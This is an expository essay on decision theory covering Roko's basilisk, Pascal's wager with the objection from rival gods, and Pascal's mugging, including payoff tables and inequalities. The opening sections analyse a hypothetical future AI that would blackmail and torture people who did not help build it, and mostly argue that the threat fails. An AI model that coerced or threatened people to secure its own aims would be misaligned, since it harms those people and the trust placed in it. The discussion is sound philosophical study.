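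Yudkowsky also objected that an AI acting on human values would not torture people for failing to help it, because torture and blackmail violate those values. He put the probability at about zero. The post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* concedes that Roko's AI seems unlikely and substitutes one whose goal depends directly on its own existence. Such an AI would have no moral objection to torture. But Roko had reason to expect a benevolent AI, because people were trying to build one, and it is less clear why anyone would try to build the substitute.

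### Punishing after the fact

LessWrong commenters quickly objected to Roko's post that the AI would use resources and gain nothing by punishing people after they have chosen. The same objection applies in the case of A₂ and the engineer.

Under CDT, this is enough to decide whether the AI should punish. EDT gives the same answer if the AI has complete records of donations, since deciding to punish would give it no new evidence about who donated.

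The logical theories don't settle whether the AI would punish. An AI that followed one of them could punish for the same reason that followers of functional decision theory pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. It would choose the policy that does best overall, given that people in the past were predicting its policy, and would count each punishment as a drawback of the policy that requires it. Yudkowsky conceded this point on Reddit in 2014, writing that most arguments for cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma are implicitly also arguments against this first objection to the basilisk.

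An AI that began with CDT might rewrite itself to become better at making deals, since CDT can recommend adopting a policy of keeping promises and carrying out threats. But CDT would recommend this only for its future effects, so the rewritten AI would have a reason to honour only those predictions that people made after the change. It could punish the donors of 2010 on these grounds only if it had used a logical theory from the beginning.

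Its builders could also install the punishment directly, much as Alice in Nelson's puzzle built her promise into her AI. The AI would then need no reason of its own to follow through, but the builders would need a reason to install the punishment, and a group that announced such a plan would be threatening its own supporters. Finally, an AI might punish past conduct to impress others it still had to deal with. That would make sense under CDT, but the AI would then be trying to influence its contemporaries, and it would need rivals or subjects it could not control more easily by other means.

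### The knowledge that the threat requires

Yudkowsky's second objection also applies to an AI that uses a logical theory. A threatener does best when its victim believes the threat and it then punishes no one. For the threat to work, the human must therefore be able to tell an AI that would really punish from one that would only benefit from being feared. Yudkowsky compared this with the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would most like to defect while the other expects cooperation. Two AIs that knew each other very well and badly wanted to cooperate might overcome the problem. He thought nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a victim of such blackmail even on purpose.

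A simple model shows what kind of knowledge matters. Let *B* be the AI's gain if a person donates and *c* the cost of punishing a person who does not. Suppose the person donates exactly when she expects punishment, and that she predicts the AI's policy correctly with probability *r*, whichever policy it has. An AI that punishes gets the donation with probability *r* and has to punish her with probability 1 − *r*. An AI that never punishes still gets the donation with probability 1 − *r*, because she sometimes fears it by mistake. The expected payoffs are:

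Punish: *r* · *B* − (1 − *r*) · *c*

Never punish: (1 − *r*) · *B*

Punishing is the better policy only if

*r* > (*B* + *c*) / (2*B* + *c*)

| Cost of punishing, compared with the gain from a donation | Accuracy the person needs |
|---|---|
| One tenth as large | more than 52.4% |
| Equal | more than 66.7% |
| Ten times as large | more than 91.7% |

If the person only guesses, *r* is 50% and the AI never gains by punishing. It also gains nothing by punishing someone who is terrified for reasons unconnected with what the AI would actually do, because she donates under either policy. Fear therefore gives the AI an incentive to punish only if the fear depends on the AI's real policy.

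The table also shows that the human need not be a nearly perfect predictor. If punishment would use little of an AI's vast resources, predicting slightly better than chance would be enough. A benevolent AI would need far better predictors, because it would count the victim's suffering as a serious harm. The objection therefore depends mainly on whether people can predict any better than chance. They do not know which AI will come to power or how it will make decisions. Even if they guessed its goals correctly, they might not know whether it would punish or bluff, because AIs with exactly the same goals could differ on this.

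A defender of the argument can point out that people often predict one another without reading anyone's code. If a person and an AI work through the same decision theory problem, they may reach the same conclusion for the same reasons, which would create the required dependence. The AI's simpler goal in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* might make this easier. But the AI would also consider the advantages of bluffing, and a person is unlikely to follow that reasoning as far as a much more capable AI could.

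The threat requires people to understand the AI, however well the AI might understand them. The AI could learn from good records who had donated and why, but people have no reason to gain the understanding that the threat requires. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would work so hard to understand a blackmailer when success would only give it a motive to carry out its threats.

### Whether the human would give in

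A threat is useless against someone who would ignore it. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an AI that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a computer virus that would cost each of them at least 150 million dollars, and can demand 100 million from the AI to stop it. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only if almost sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, an AI using causal decision theory (CDT) would pay, since losing 100 million is better than losing 150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI were certain to refuse, the researcher would never release it.

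Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar result for functional decision theory. A follower of the theory who receives a blackmail letter refuses to pay, because when she imagines refusing, she must also imagine that the blackmailer predicted her refusal and never sent the letter. Roko needed a logical theory to explain why the AI would punish, but if the donors follow the same theory, threatening them may not work. In the model above, a person who never gives in donates nothing under either policy, so the AI can only lose by punishing her.

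Real people may well be less steadfast, however, and a policy of refusing protects someone only if the threatener takes it into account. An AI that chose one policy for all donors might accept the drawbacks of punishing a few who refused because many others would pay. Armstrong's countess has no protection, because she treats the baron's plan as fixed before she chooses.

Some people might also refuse because they do not fear the punishment. If the AI arrives after they die, it can punish only a simulated copy of them. RationalWiki's article points out that this matters only to people who regard such a copy as themselves, and that the AI would have to build the copy from information that no longer exists. Neither point would reassure someone who expects to be alive when the AI arrives.

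### The deletion and the ban

Roko wrote that the idea had already given someone at the institute nightmares. Yudkowsky responded furiously, calling Roko an idiot and warning readers not to think about a superintelligence blackmailing them in enough detail to give it a motive to follow through. Within hours he had deleted the post and its comments, with a notice saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He banned the subject from LessWrong, and Roko left the site. Members later named the idea after a 1988 story by David Langford, in which a "basilisk" is an image that kills anyone who sees it.

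The ban drew far more attention to the argument than the post had. In protest, one member threatened to email right-wing bloggers each time a moderator deleted something, hoping to provoke harmful regulation that would make a global catastrophe slightly more likely. Yudkowsky did not give in to that threat either. The ban had ended by October 2015, when Bensinger invited members to discuss the subject again.

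In 2014 Yudkowsky said that shouting at Roko had been foolish and called the deletion "a huge mistake". He said he had never thought Roko's version was correct, but had feared that somebody might find a variant that worked. He had seen no reason to let the discussion continue, because knowing about such a variant could only harm people. His 2010 comment is broadly consistent with this. In it he treated some kind of acausal blackmail as a real danger, but described ignoring all such blackmail as the obvious solution. Bensinger argued that a loud public rebuke was the wrong response if a dangerous variant seemed plausible, and that if it did not, a ban was a poor way to teach people about dangerous information.

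Because members could not discuss the argument on LessWrong, outsiders learned about it largely from RationalWiki. A report spread that members generally believed it, and in July 2014 the magazine Slate described them as "freaked out". Bensinger answers that commenters had quickly rejected the argument, and that the articles accusing people of using it to solicit donations never gave an example. RationalWiki's article claims more narrowly that *some* members took the idea seriously and some suffered real distress. Roko's own fears and the reported nightmares support that claim, but don't show that the forum as a whole accepted the argument. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread from November 2014 about a webcomic that had mentioned the basilisk, members mostly criticised how Yudkowsky had handled the affair or joked about selling plush basilisks to raise money. The thread is weak evidence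 of what people thought in 2010 because it was written four years later.

The story still circulates despite these corrections. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) describes the thought experiment as popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists".

### Only one AI with demands

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2018) treats the episode as a case of religious thinking in a secular community and traces the influence of older religious arguments on the thought experiment. Writers often compare it with Pascal's wager, to which critics object that one god might punish the belief that another rewards. Roko's argument leaves out the corresponding possibility. His post did mention misaligned AIs, but as partners in acausal trade, and only the benevolent AI threatened donors. Likewise, Alice has to consider only Bob. If another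 program might one day punish her for leaving money to Bob, knowing Bob's code perfectly would not be enough for her to decide whether to pay.

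## Pascal's wager and the objection from rival gods

Pascal's wager is an argument that people should believe in God out of prudence, even if they think God probably does not exist. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) set it out in his *Pensées*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes it as almost the first use of decision theory. Critics object that another god might reward different or even opposite behaviour, and the symmetry argument comes from this objection.

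Pascal wrote that "Reason can decide nothing here", but he thought that everyone must bet either for or against God's existence. People who bet on God gain an infinitely happy life if they win and give up very little if they lose.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | finite |
| Do not bet on God | finite | finite |

In this version unbelievers simply cease to exist when they die. If *p* is the probability that God exists, the expected utilities are:

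EU(bet on God) = *p* · ∞ + (1 − *p*) · (a finite value) = ∞

EU(do not bet) = a finite value

The result is the same for every *p* above zero, so Pascal does not have to show that God is likely. Few people can believe something at will, so betting on God means taking steps that may lead to belief, such as praying or joining a religious community.

The philosopher Denis Diderot replied to Pascal's wager that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". Duncan develops this remark into a series of larger tables in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2018).

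### A second god and a third

Suppose there might be a god who saves only Christians or a god who saves only Muslims.

| | Christian-favouring god | Muslim-favouring god | No god |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite |
| Choose neither | finite | finite | finite |

Believing in Christianity and believing in Islam now both have infinite expected utility, so Pascal's argument can't favour one over the other. But non-belief still has only finite expected utility, so Diderot's reply leaves the non-believer looking as imprudent as before. The philosopher Jeff Jordan accepts this result and defends an "ecumenical" wager, in which it is better to pick some religion than none.

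A non-believer might add to the wager a god who saves everybody. Non-belief would then have infinite expected utility too, but Duncan points out that it would still look like a worse bet than Christianity. The non-believer wins only if this generous god exists, whereas a Christian also wins if the god who favours Christians exists.

What the non-believer needs is a god who saves only people without religious belief.

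| | Christian-favouring god (*pc*) | Muslim-favouring god (*pi*) | Sceptic-favouring god (*ps*) | No god (*pn*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
| Choose Islam | f₄ | ∞ | f₅ | f₆ |
| Choose non-belief | f₇ | f₈ | ∞ | f₉ |

Each of the three options now has an infinite payoff in exactly one column, so all three have infinite expected utility. The non-believer only has to admit that the sceptic-favouring god might exist. Such a god need not be absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* describes a "Professor's God" who rewards people for remaining sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who adopt a religion out of self-interest.

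Michael Martin, in a text hosted by Internet Infidels, imagines a harsher being called the Perverse Master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, this god punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. He is an opposite-demand rival to Pascal's God, because each punishes what the other rewards. The Christian-favouring and Muslim-favouring gods are milder rivals, since both prefer a believer to a sceptic.

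The opposing reward need not come from a god. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers discuss a suggestion by Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober that undiscovered laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. If the decision table includes infinite punishments as well as infinite rewards, each option's expected utility contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined rather than zero.

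### Why a non-zero probability is not enough

Duncan calls the objection "ambitious" if it claims to defeat Pascal however unlikely the sceptic-favouring god may be. He thinks this version fails, and illustrates why with two lottery tickets. An urn holds 999,999 black marbles and one white one. The ticket SAFE BET wins if someone draws a black marble, and LONG SHOT wins if someone draws the white one. If the prize is a million dollars, everybody should choose SAFE BET, and a prize of a trillion units of happiness makes the choice even clearer. But if the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected utility, and the standard calculation no longer favours either.

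It would be absurd to conclude that the two tickets are equally good. Any sensible repair to the theory must favour the ticket with better odds, and the same reasoning then applies to gods. The non-believer therefore has to show that a god who favours sceptics is likely enough, not merely possible.

The flaw is the rule that any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. Pascal needs this rule to make the probability of God irrelevant, but it also damages his own argument. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek noticed that tossing a coin and betting on God only if it lands heads also has infinite expected utility, since half of infinity is infinity. So does brushing one's teeth, if there is some small chance that it will lead to salvation. A critic who uses the same rule to defend the sceptic-favouring god has therefore not found a special weakness in religious belief, because under that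 rule nobody has a reason to choose one action over another.

### Duncan's inequality

Duncan proposes repairing the wager by replacing ∞ with *H*, a finite number large enough to swamp every worldly value. Hájek had objected to finite rewards because there is always a larger number, so God could have offered something better and rival sects could keep outbidding one another. Duncan answers that *H* only represents the idea that salvation is incomparably good and does not measure how much happiness it contains.

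Putting *H* into the table with three gods gives:

EU(Christianity) = *pc* · *H* + *pi* · f₁ + *ps* · f₂ + *pn* · f₃

EU(non-belief) = *pc* · f₇ + *pi* · f₈ + *ps* · *H* + *pn* · f₉

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting the terms in *H* leaves:

EU(Christianity) − EU(non-belief) = *H* · (*pc* − *ps*) − *fa*

Here *fa* = *pc* · f₇ + *pi* · f₈ + *pn* · f₉ − *pi* · f₁ − *ps* · f₂ − *pn* · f₃. It is the worldly advantage that non-belief has over Christianity in the cases where they do not bring salvation. Christianity is therefore the better bet only if

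*pc* − *ps* > *fa* / *H*

Since *H* is enormous and *fa* is ordinary, the right-hand side is almost zero, so the choice depends almost entirely on which of the two gods is more likely. Duncan notes that a probability of 0.00002 for the Christian-favouring god against 0.00001 for its rival would be enough to make belief far better.

Suppose that *fa* is 10. The following table shows what that difference of 0.00001 is worth as the reward grows.

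| Reward *H* | *pc* − *ps* must exceed | Advantage of belief if *pc* is higher by 0.00001 | Advantage of belief if *ps* is higher by 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 0.00001 | 0 | −20 |
| One billion | 0.00000001 | 9,990 | −10,010 |
| One trillion | 0.00000000001 | 9,999,990 | −10,000,010 |

The two gods cancel, leaving worldly considerations to decide, only if *pc* and *ps* differ by less than *fa*/*H*. Anyone who says they cancel needs an argument that the difference is that small. Multiplying the reward on both sides by a thousand makes the permitted difference a thousand times smaller, so any difference between the probabilities matters more as the stakes rise.

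### Can anyone say which god is likelier?

Duncan defends a "modest" objection that a responsible person cannot tell which of the two probabilities is higher. He does not claim that they are equal.

Duncan begins by arguing that a morally perfect god would not base salvation on innocent beliefs. The philosopher Philip Quinn had replied that nobody deserves salvation, so God wrongs no one by withholding it. Duncan compares this with a teacher who gives Halloween sweets to every pupil except one with red hair. No pupil deserved a sweet, but the teacher has still acted arbitrarily. Duncan admits that his argument is not certain, so he gives the Christian-favouring god and the sceptic-favouring god each a probability of a small fraction of 1% instead of zero.

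Some of the remaining evidence favours each god. The New Testament gives some support to the Christian-favouring god, while no scripture supports the sceptic-favouring god. Duncan thinks this support is extremely weak, because people who were not eyewitnesses wrote the Gospels decades after the events and because other religions have their own scriptures and miracles. In favour of the sceptic-favouring god, Pascal's wager is meant for people who lack sufficient evidence for God. Sceptics in that situation reason well when they decline to believe, so a god who saves them is at least rewarding a kind of virtue. Duncan finds it less preposterous that a perfect god would hide the evidence and reward people for withholding belief than that he would hide it and reward people for believing anyway. He concludes that nobody can weigh such considerations precisely enough to detect a difference of,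 say, 0.001%.

The low ceiling on both probabilities does little to support this conclusion. If each is below 0.1%, they can still differ by 0.05%, which is worth 500,000 units when *H* is a billion. Duncan therefore relies on the claim that people cannot judge the difference, but people who cannot judge it do not thereby know that it is zero. If someone can say only that *pc* − *ps* lies between −0.000001 and 0.000001, and *H* is a trillion, the advantage of belief lies between about minus one million and plus one million. The 10 units of worldly advantage would favour non-belief if the probabilities were exactly equal, but they are too small to decide the matter across this range.

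This is still enough for Duncan's stated purpose, since Pascal can't show that the non-believer is imprudent if the calculation has no definite answer. But it works only for people whose credences are imprecise. Someone who assigns an exact probability to each god will nearly always find one god more probable, and should then bet on that god. Philosophers disagree about whether rational credences can be imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Susanna Rinard that a rational person's range of credences for God's existence must lie wholly above zero. Duncan could accept this restriction, because two ranges that both lie above zero can still overlap.

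Some of Duncan's evidence is also open to dispute. He doesn't examine the reliability of scripture in detail, and a reader who thinks it more reliable than he does has a reason to put *pc* above *ps*. He also considers morally flawed gods, to whom the moral argument does not apply. He replies that scripture doesn't support a flawed god who favours Christians, since Christians worship a perfect one. This reply seems too quick, because a flawed god who wanted Christian worshippers might well inspire a book that called him perfect, while a flawed god who preferred sceptics would have less reason to. The book's existence would then make the first god slightly more probable than the second, which is enough for Pascal's argument if *H* is large enough.

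### Betting on the likeliest god

Several defenders of Pascal accept that rival gods must be considered and tell people to choose among them by probability. George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected utility, a person should take the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. Jordan adopts a similar rule, under which SAFE BET is better than LONG SHOT and betting outright is better than tossing the coin. Roy Sorensen objected that the rule was ad hoc, since nothing in decision theory supported it.

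Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, tries to provide that support. He uses the gambles a person would accept to measure how good one outcome is relative to another, rather than giving each outcome its own utility. Someone who would give up any worldly good for the slightest chance of salvation values worldly goods at 0 relative to salvation, and salvation itself at 1. Bartha keeps most of the usual axioms of decision theory. He drops the one that says a middling outcome is always as good as some gamble between a better outcome and a worse one, because infinite rewards violate it.

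If two gods, A and B, exist with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ and each saves only its own followers, the table now contains only ones and zeros.

| | A exists (*q*₁) | B exists (*q*₂) | No god exists | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | *q*₁ |
| Bet on B | 0 | 1 | 0 | *q*₂ |
| Bet on neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best bet is the more probable god, and the tie remains only if the probabilities are equal. A god who favours sceptics would add a column to the decision table in which non-belief scores 1, so atheism could be the best bet for someone who thought that god likely enough. Bartha accepts this. He thinks the objection exposes Pascal's hidden and implausible assumption that every other source of infinite reward has zero probability.

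Equally probable gods may not tie if they offer different rewards. Bartha imagines two gods who both offer endless life, Argle with finite happiness at each moment and Bargle with infinite happiness at each moment. He thinks it reasonable to treat the two rewards alike when the alternative is an ordinary death, so the choice depends on which god is more probable. But a person who would trade certain salvation from Argle for a tiny chance of Bargle's should bet on Bargle, however unlikely he is.

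Jackson and Rogers compare endless rewards by calculating their values over longer and longer periods and finding the ratio they approach. In their main example, a man called Peter considers eight worldviews. He gives atheism a credence of 50%, and after 100 years it is easily the best choice. As the period grows without limit, the worldviews with endless afterlives overtake it. Peter gives 3% each to Islam, Hinduism and Mormonism, and all three offer the same reward, but punishment in the Islamic hell is twice as painful. Islam ends with a score of 5, Hinduism and Mormonism with 4, Christianity with 3 and atheism with 2. The numbers are made up, but the example shows that a harsher penalty can decide between equally likely gods who promise the same reward.

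### Simplicity and tradition

To judge which god is most likely to exist, William Lycan and Schlesinger borrow a method from science, where researchers prefer the simplest of the theories that fit the same observations. On this view, an invented god with peculiar demands is less probable than one whose description has no arbitrary details.

Bradley Armour-Garb argues in *Betting on God* (1999) that Schlesinger's method fails, although he thinks the problem of many gods has another solution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related difficulty for Schlesinger's appeals to simplicity, testimony and the principle that everything has a sufficient reason. Anyone who already finds that these considerations point to one kind of god is probably a believer and doesn't need the wager. Simplicity also seems better for ruling out eccentric gods than for ruling out the most important rival,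 because a god who saves those who believe without evidence is no simpler than a god who saves those who do not believe without evidence.

Jordan instead wants people to ignore gods who lack the backing of a living tradition. He thinks people may ignore gods invented by philosophers, just as they properly ignore the possibility that a tossed coin will land on its edge. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, answers that long traditions also held that demons cause disease, so survival alone is poor evidence of truth. Under Jordan's rule, the first Christians and the first Muslims would also have had to ignore their own religions, since neither yet had a tradition behind it.

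Considering only traditional religions does not remove every rival that makes the opposite demand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a form of atheistic Buddhism in which people reach nirvana only by clearing their minds, and thoughts about God get in the way. On that view, following Pascal's advice would keep someone from reaching the highest good.

### Beliefs that follow the bets

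Pascal expected that people who acted like believers would gradually come to believe. Bartha's *Many gods, many wagers* (2012) follows this process through repeated rounds, using a model from evolutionary theory. Oppy (2018), in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, gives the rule for updating the credence pᵢ in each possibility:

new pᵢ = pᵢ · Uᵢ / Û

Uᵢ is the expected relative utility of betting on that possibility, and Û is the average of these utilities across all bets, weighted by current credences. Credence therefore shifts towards possibilities whose bets do better than average.

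A jealous god saves only those who bet on him, while a very nice god saves everyone, so betting on the jealous god brings salvation whichever of the two exists. A person who starts with 50% credence in the jealous god moves to 67% after one round of updating, 86% after two and 98% after three. With two jealous gods, the same updating rule turns a small lead into near certainty. Credences of 51% and 49% pass 99% and 1% after seven rounds. Exactly equal credences stay equal, but the slightest disturbance pushes them toward one god or the other.

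Bartha requires acceptable credences to be stable, meaning that they return to their original values after a small disturbance. He also requires them to survive the addition of new gods. Complete confidence in one jealous god, such as Pascal's, passes both tests. Bartha was unsure whether other kinds of god could also pass.

Oppy gives two examples that cause trouble. The first is a "jealous cartel", a group of gods who each save anyone who bets on any member. A person who starts with equal credence in a lone jealous god, two cartel gods, a very perverse god and a very nice god ends up with all their credence in the cartel. Credence can still shift between the cartel's members, so the result isn't strictly stable, but Oppy sees no reason to require strict stability. The second example is a god who rewards people for virtuously refusing to wager. Refusing is not a bet on any god, so the updating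 rule cannot apply to it.

The model also raises the credence in a god because betting on that god brings a reward. Oppy lists this among general worries about Pascal's reasoning, since a reward for believing something is not evidence that it is true. People who distinguish reward from evidence can follow the calculation without learning anything about whether *pc* is higher than *ps*.

### Which gods belong in the table

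Pasternack does without probabilities. He treats the wager as a decision under ignorance, in which a person knows only that each god's probability is above zero. Such a person cannot bet on the likeliest god, so Pasternack asks which gods a person who reasons by wagering can coherently choose. He rejects several kinds:

| God | Pasternack's reason for rejecting the bet |
|---|---|
| A trickster, such as the Norse god Loki | He treats the same choice differently each time, so no payoff can go in the table |
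| A god who saves everyone | Betting on this god gains nothing, since the reward comes anyway |
| An evil deceiver who corrupts people's reasoning | Anyone who accepted this god could not trust the calculation that led there |
| A god who saves only wearers of purple slippers | Practical reason, as Kant understood it, presupposes that happiness will match moral worth |

He deals similarly with gods who forbid wagering. A person who wagers sincerely cannot choose such a god without abandoning the wager.

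This removes the option of wagering on such a god but not the possibility that the god exists. In Duncan's example, nobody bets on the sceptic-favouring god. The non-believer only allows that this god might exist, in which case people who chose Christianity lose and people who chose nothing win. The Perverse Master likewise remains a danger to people who wager, whether or not anyone can coherently wager for him. Kant's requirement may also exclude too much. If Duncan is right that salvation by belief is unjust, the requirement would rule out Pascal's God along with the god of the slippers. Pasternack aims to shift the burden to critics, who must then check each god they invent against his requirements, and he does not claim a complete rebuttal.

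Critics can still invent gods without limit. Richard Gale imagined a god who saves only believers who step on exactly one crack in the pavement in their lives, another who requires two cracks, and so on. Jackson and Rogers respond that every decision involves endlessly many possibilities and that people must always ignore most of them. Franklin similarly says in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* that philosophers can invent gods with strange motives, but safety engineers at nuclear power plants cannot indulge in such speculation. Sorensen answers that ignoring an unlikely possibility seems irrational when the stakes are high enough.

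An endless list of gods does not produce symmetry by itself. Infinitely many gods cannot all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1. Oppy notes that a person could give the god of *n* cracks a probability of 1/2ⁿ, which makes the one-crack god twice as likely as the two-crack god. Each god could still have an equally probable rival that demands the opposite, but a critic would have to give a reason for matching the probabilities exactly.

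## Pascal's mugger and the objection from rival muggers

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a small sum and promises an enormous reward, or threatens an enormous harm. Hardly anyone would believe the stranger, but a tiny credence multiplied by a large enough reward or harm still outweighs the small sum, so an agent who maximises expected utility seems bound to pay. The stranger's reward is finite, unlike the reward in Pascal's wager, which makes it much harder to claim that rival possibilities cancel out.

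### The threat and the offer

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. Even 3↑↑↑3, a far smaller number, is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high. Yudkowsky worried about agents that judge a hypothesis's probability by program length, like the AI in Nelson's coin puzzle. A very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3, so naming a vastly larger number of victims hardly lengthens the hypothesis, and the harm grows much faster than the probability shrinks.

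Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tells Pascal that he has magical powers and can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values each extra day as much as the last. He gives a credence of one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) that the mugger would keep any promise he made, however extravagant. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days, for an expected gain of

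10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 days

Pascal sees no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet. As the LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* observes, a person with a policy of ignoring threats can dismiss Yudkowsky's mugger, but that policy doesn't apply to Bostrom's, who makes an offer instead.

### What changes when the reward is finite

Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* how a large finite reward avoids several objections to the wager that depend on infinity. For example, the objection about betting on God by coin toss no longer applies. If Pascal tosses a coin to decide whether to pay the mugger, his expected gain is 49.5 days instead of 99, so he should pay without tossing.

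Replacing infinite stakes with finite ones also removes the easiest way to make rivals cancel out. Yudkowsky remarks that infinite rewards from rival gods are easy to treat as equal, since all infinities seem to be the same size. With finite stakes, an AI that really did the calculation would act on any tiny differences that remained between the probabilities.

Finite stakes give Pascal one new defence, because his credence can fall as the promise grows. He uses this defence early in Bostrom's dialogue, when he says the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. He loses it when he agrees to assign the same credence to every possible promise.

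### The mugger's boss

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, rewrite the rest of the dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He refuses to name one credence for all promises. Instead he gives a function for his credence that the mugger would deliver *x* promised days of bliss:

P(*x*) = 1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

For one day, this is about one in a billion. P(*x*) times *x* is always less than a millionth of a day, so no single promise is worth giving up a wallet for.

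Pascal does not yet know how many days the mugger will promise, so he guesses that the chance of a promise of *n* days is 1/2ⁿ. The expected value of the offer is then

Σ *n* / (2ⁿ × 10⁶ × (*n* + 1,000)) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹ days

(Hiller and Hasan print 1 × 10⁻⁹, but nothing depends on the difference.) The mugger responds by producing his boss. Whenever he would have promised *n* days, she says, 2ⁿ other muggers are silently promising Pascal the same. Each term in the sum must now be multiplied by 2ⁿ, which removes the 2ⁿ underneath and leaves

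Σ *n* / (10⁶ × (*n* + 1,000))

| Days promised (*n*) | Term with one mugger | Term with 2ⁿ muggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | almost 10⁻⁶ |

The terms in the right-hand column approach a millionth of a day, so their sum grows without limit. It passes one day, the value of the wallet, after roughly a million terms. Pascal objects that the story about the boss has a probability of only one in 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸), but the sum still grows without limit after he divides it by that number.

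Pascal could replace *x* with 2ˣ in his function. The new sum converges to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ days, so he can keep his wallet. The mugger objects that this is ad hoc, since Pascal was content with the old function until he saw what it implied. Refusing to give any function would be just as arbitrary, and assigning the same credence to every promise would leave him open to the mugging in Bostrom's original story.

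Pascal gives in too easily. He assigns the boss's story the same credence however many muggers it involves, which repeats the mistake his function was supposed to prevent. A story with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ muggers could reasonably be far less credible than a story with two. Still, his credence would have to fall fast enough to keep pace with the number of muggers, however many she describes, and Hiller and Hasan are right that he has no independent argument for a function that steep.

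### Pairing off the muggers

A stranger steps forward and asks how Pascal knows that the other figures in the alley are working with the mugger. If Pascal refuses to pay, one of them might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss *because* he refused. Pascal thinks this is no less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The expected reward for refusing then matches the expected reward for paying, so Pascal should refuse, because paying would also lose him his wallet.

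Hiller and Hasan explain the mugger's success by a difference in salience. A possibility is decision-theoretically salient once a person has included it in the calculation, even if only as one member of a long series. The mugger made the remote rewards for paying salient, but not those for refusing. Their rule lets Pascal disregard a newly salient chance of a reward if he had overlooked an equally probable chance of an equal reward for the opposite choice. To disregard a whole series of chances, he must be able to match it one to one with a series for the opposite choice. The chances in each pair must be equal in probability and size of reward, since otherwise he could pair each reward for paying with a larger one for refusing and get whatever result he liked.

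Pascal first tries a simpler rule, under which all outcomes that break the laws of nature are equally improbable. The mugger points out that some of these outcomes are combinations of others and must be less probable than their parts. The stranger's version avoids this problem because it compares only matching outcomes. In his example, the wallet grows wings. If the mugger takes it home, it is more likely to land in his sink, but if Pascal keeps it, it is more likely by the same amount to land in Pascal's.

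The rule does not let Pascal ignore every small probability. The mugger might be about to knock him out, and one can divide that danger into trillions of possible moments, each with a tiny probability. But moving away makes the blow less likely at each moment and does not create an equal risk of other blows, so Pascal should step back. Similarly, a car journey might improve or worsen the climate by some tiny amount, but it is more likely to worsen it, so a driver should count the risk. Hiller and Hasan therefore claim to keep classical decision theory intact.

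### When a spoken offer breaks the symmetry

The obvious objection is that only one of the muggers has actually promised anything. Bostrom's mugger says that his word must count at least a little in his favour. Hiller and Hasan answer with Bayes' theorem, under which evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true:

odds of powers after the mugging = odds before × P(mugging, given powers) / P(mugging, given no powers)

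A being with nearly unlimited powers would have much less need for Pascal's wallet than an ordinary fraud would. The fraction is therefore below one, and hearing the offer should make Pascal less confident that the man has powers.

This is a good reply to the claim that the mugger's words make his powers more credible. It leaves open whether the words tell Pascal which choice such a being would reward, and the choice between paying and refusing turns on that. Let *q*₁ be his credence that he will receive a reward *R* if he pays, *q*₂ his credence that he will receive it if he refuses, and *w* the value of the wallet. As with Duncan's inequality for rival gods, he should pay only if

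(*q*₁ − *q*₂) · *R* > *w*

If *q*₂ is 10⁻¹⁶ and the wallet is worth one day, very slight evidence is enough:

| Days promised | How far *q*₁ must exceed *q*₂ |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1 part in 100 |
| 10²⁰ | 1 part in 10,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 1 part in 100 trillion |

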